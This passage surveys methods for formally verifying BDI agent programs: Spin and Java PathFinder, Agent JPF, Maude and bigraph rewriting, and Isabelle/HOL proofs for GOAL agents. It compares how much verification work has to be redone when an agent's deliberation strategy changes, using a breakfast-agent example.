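The property is that r1 at some point intends to continue its search and believes that it is checking squares for garbage. JPF visited fewer states than Spin but took about a thousand times as long, processing roughly 3.5 states a second compared with Spin's 5,000. Bordini and colleagues say JPF is slower because it works on compiled code instead of an abstract model.

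The false property shows the value of an exhaustive search. It states that whenever r1 believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. Although r1 takes everything it finds to r2, the property can fail because r2 may burn the last piece while r1 is still standing beside it and has not yet updated its beliefs. At that moment r1 believes there is garbage, but there will never be any at r2's position again. The fault was in the property, which did not allow for out-of-date beliefs. The SimpleAPL logic could not have revealed this case, since it assumes that beliefs are always correct.

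Verifying larger programs requires ways to reduce the number of states. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues also developed *property-based slicing*, which removes the parts of an AgentSpeak program that cannot affect the property being verified, and applied it to a Mars rover scenario. Alechina and colleagues suggest a similar method for reducing the number of frame axioms.

### Running the interpreter inside the checker

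Translating a whole language into Promela is laborious, and the work must be redone for each new language. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with two pieces of software. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a collection of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages. Agent JPF (AJPF) is an extended version of JPF that runs such an interpreter and explores all its possible executions.

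AIL represents beliefs, plans, intentions and the deliberation cycle in a standard way. To add a language, a developer implements its transition rules in Java, reusing existing ones where possible, and arranges them into stages. The interpreter signals AJPF when it reaches a state that matters for the property being checked, so AJPF can ignore the small internal steps in between. Dennis and Farwer designed the language Gwendolen to test this arrangement and to give the AIL classes a default semantics. Dennis and colleagues also implemented GOAL and SAAPL. AJPF can check systems whose agents use different languages.

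AJPF's main advantage is that it checks the program that will actually run. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, cite this as a reason to let a BDI agent make the high-level decisions for a robot in a nuclear waste store. The check takes place before deployment, so it does not slow the robot down. One could check, for example, that the agent eventually believes it has reached its destination.

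Dennis and colleagues themselves call AJPF "relatively slow", a weakness it inherits from JPF. They also do not prove that an interpreter correctly implements its language's operational semantics. A mistake in the interpreter does not invalidate the result for an agent that runs on that same interpreter, but the result may not hold on another interpreter for the language.

*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) presents a way to speed up verification. AJPF builds a model of the program, which is then exported to another model checker, either Spin or Prism. Prism can check probabilistic properties. Dennis, Fisher and Webster state in this paper that the approach improves efficiency, but in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* they call the improvement only potential.

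### Rewriting rules and machine-checked proofs

Another approach is to write the operational semantics in a language that a model checker accepts as input. A Maude program is a set of rules for rewriting terms, so a configuration can be written as a term and each transition rule of the agent language as a rewriting rule. For example, the rule for a successful action replaces a configuration whose plan starts with `walk_work` by one with updated beliefs and a shorter plan. According to Alechina and colleagues, researchers have encoded agent programs and execution strategies in Maude, for languages similar to SimpleAPL, and checked temporal properties with its LTL model checker. Maude's rules closely resemble the transition rules, which leaves less room for error than a translation to Promela. Alechina suggests in her lecture that something like Maude could also make better use of the logical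 structure of beliefs, goals and plans.

Bigraphs are a graphical version of the same idea. A bigraph describes how objects are nested and linked, and rules rewrite one bigraph into another. Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder, Michele Sevegnani and Mengwei Xu have encoded the semantics of CAN, another BDI language, in this form. In one version, they leave open which events, plans and intentions the agent chooses, and give its actions probabilistic outcomes. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate which choices make success most likely, so it can help find a deliberation strategy as well as check one.

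Proof assistants check every step of a proof but rely on a person to supply the main ideas. Alexander Birch Jensen has used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise a framework for verifying GOAL agents. A GOAL program consists of conditional actions, such as "if you are at home and want breakfast, eat". As Dennis and colleagues point out, GOAL's semantics does not specify which action the agent chooses when several are possible. If a condition holds at the start and every conditional action preserves it, it holds throughout every run, whatever the agent chooses. Such proofs can also cover infinitely many states, unlike an exhaustive search.

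### When only the deliberation strategy changes

Suppose a developer has verified a property of the breakfast agent under (am) and now wants to verify it for the same program under another strategy. The work required depends on where each method represents the strategy.

| Method | Where the strategy is | What the developer changes | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDL, 2010 chapter | the program expression | the expression | the correspondence theorem, if the strategy is new, and the proof of the property |
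| PDL, 2011 paper | the axioms | the strategy's axioms | soundness, completeness and correspondence, if the strategy is new, and the proof of the property |
| AgentSpeak in Spin | the interpreter model | the selection procedures | the search |
| AJPF | the Java interpreter | the selection functions or deliberation cycle | the search |
| Maude | the rewriting rules | the rules for the strategy | the search |
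| GOAL in Isabelle/HOL | left open | nothing in the proof of an invariant | only proofs that assume a particular way of choosing |

For one finite program, a model checker usually requires the least work from the developer. Replacing a selection function may take a few lines of code, and the search is automatic, though it may take hours. With the 2011 logic, the formula stays the same and the theorems for (i), (ni), (as) and (am) already exist, though they need corrections. But the developer still needs a new proof, which a prover can find automatically only if it also has a suitable list of frame axioms.

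The logic allows some of a proof to be reused when the strategy changes. Strategies (i) and (ni) share all their axioms about actions and tests, so a lemma about the effect of `walk_work` remains valid when the developer switches between them. Only the parts of the proof about applying rules change. Switching to (as) affects more of the proof, because its axioms for actions add the condition *exec* ∨ *norules*. In contrast, a model checker normally reuses nothing from its earlier search.

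A developer can also easily check the wrong strategy with a model checker. Bordini and colleagues' interpreter gives each plan a turn in rotation, unless the user writes another selection procedure. Suppose a developer uses such a rotation to check the breakfast agent under (as). If the agent applies r1 first, it checks for rain, adopts the breakfast plan and takes its umbrella. The breakfast plan then gets its turn, so the agent eats before it leaves. If the agent applies r2 first, it eats at once. The checker would therefore report success, although (as) allows choices that make the agent miss breakfast.

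AJPF has a similar pitfall, because AIL by default selects the first applicable plan in a list. Under (ni), the result for the breakfast agent would then depend on which plan comes first. To verify a strategy that leaves a choice open, the developer has to make the selection function nondeterministic so that the checker tries every option. A6 to A12 already leave the corresponding choices open, since they specify only what the agent *may* do.

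Both methods depend on a correct description of the new strategy. In the logic, the correspondence theorem is the evidence that the axioms describe the intended strategy, if someone carries out the proof in full. The misprints in the axioms for (am) went unnoticed in a paper that treats this proof as similar to another. With AJPF, the equivalent evidence would be a proof that the modified Java code implements the strategy, but Dennis and colleagues leave that proof outside the scope of their work.

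If a developer expects to change the strategy often, it may be better to verify the agent under (i) first, because an LTL property that holds on all runs under (i), such as getting to work, also holds under the other three strategies. The developer then has to check only the remaining properties, such as eating breakfast, for each strategy.

This shortcut can fail under a fairness assumption. For example, the agent that may wait at home forever eats on every fair run under (i), but not on every fair run under (ni).
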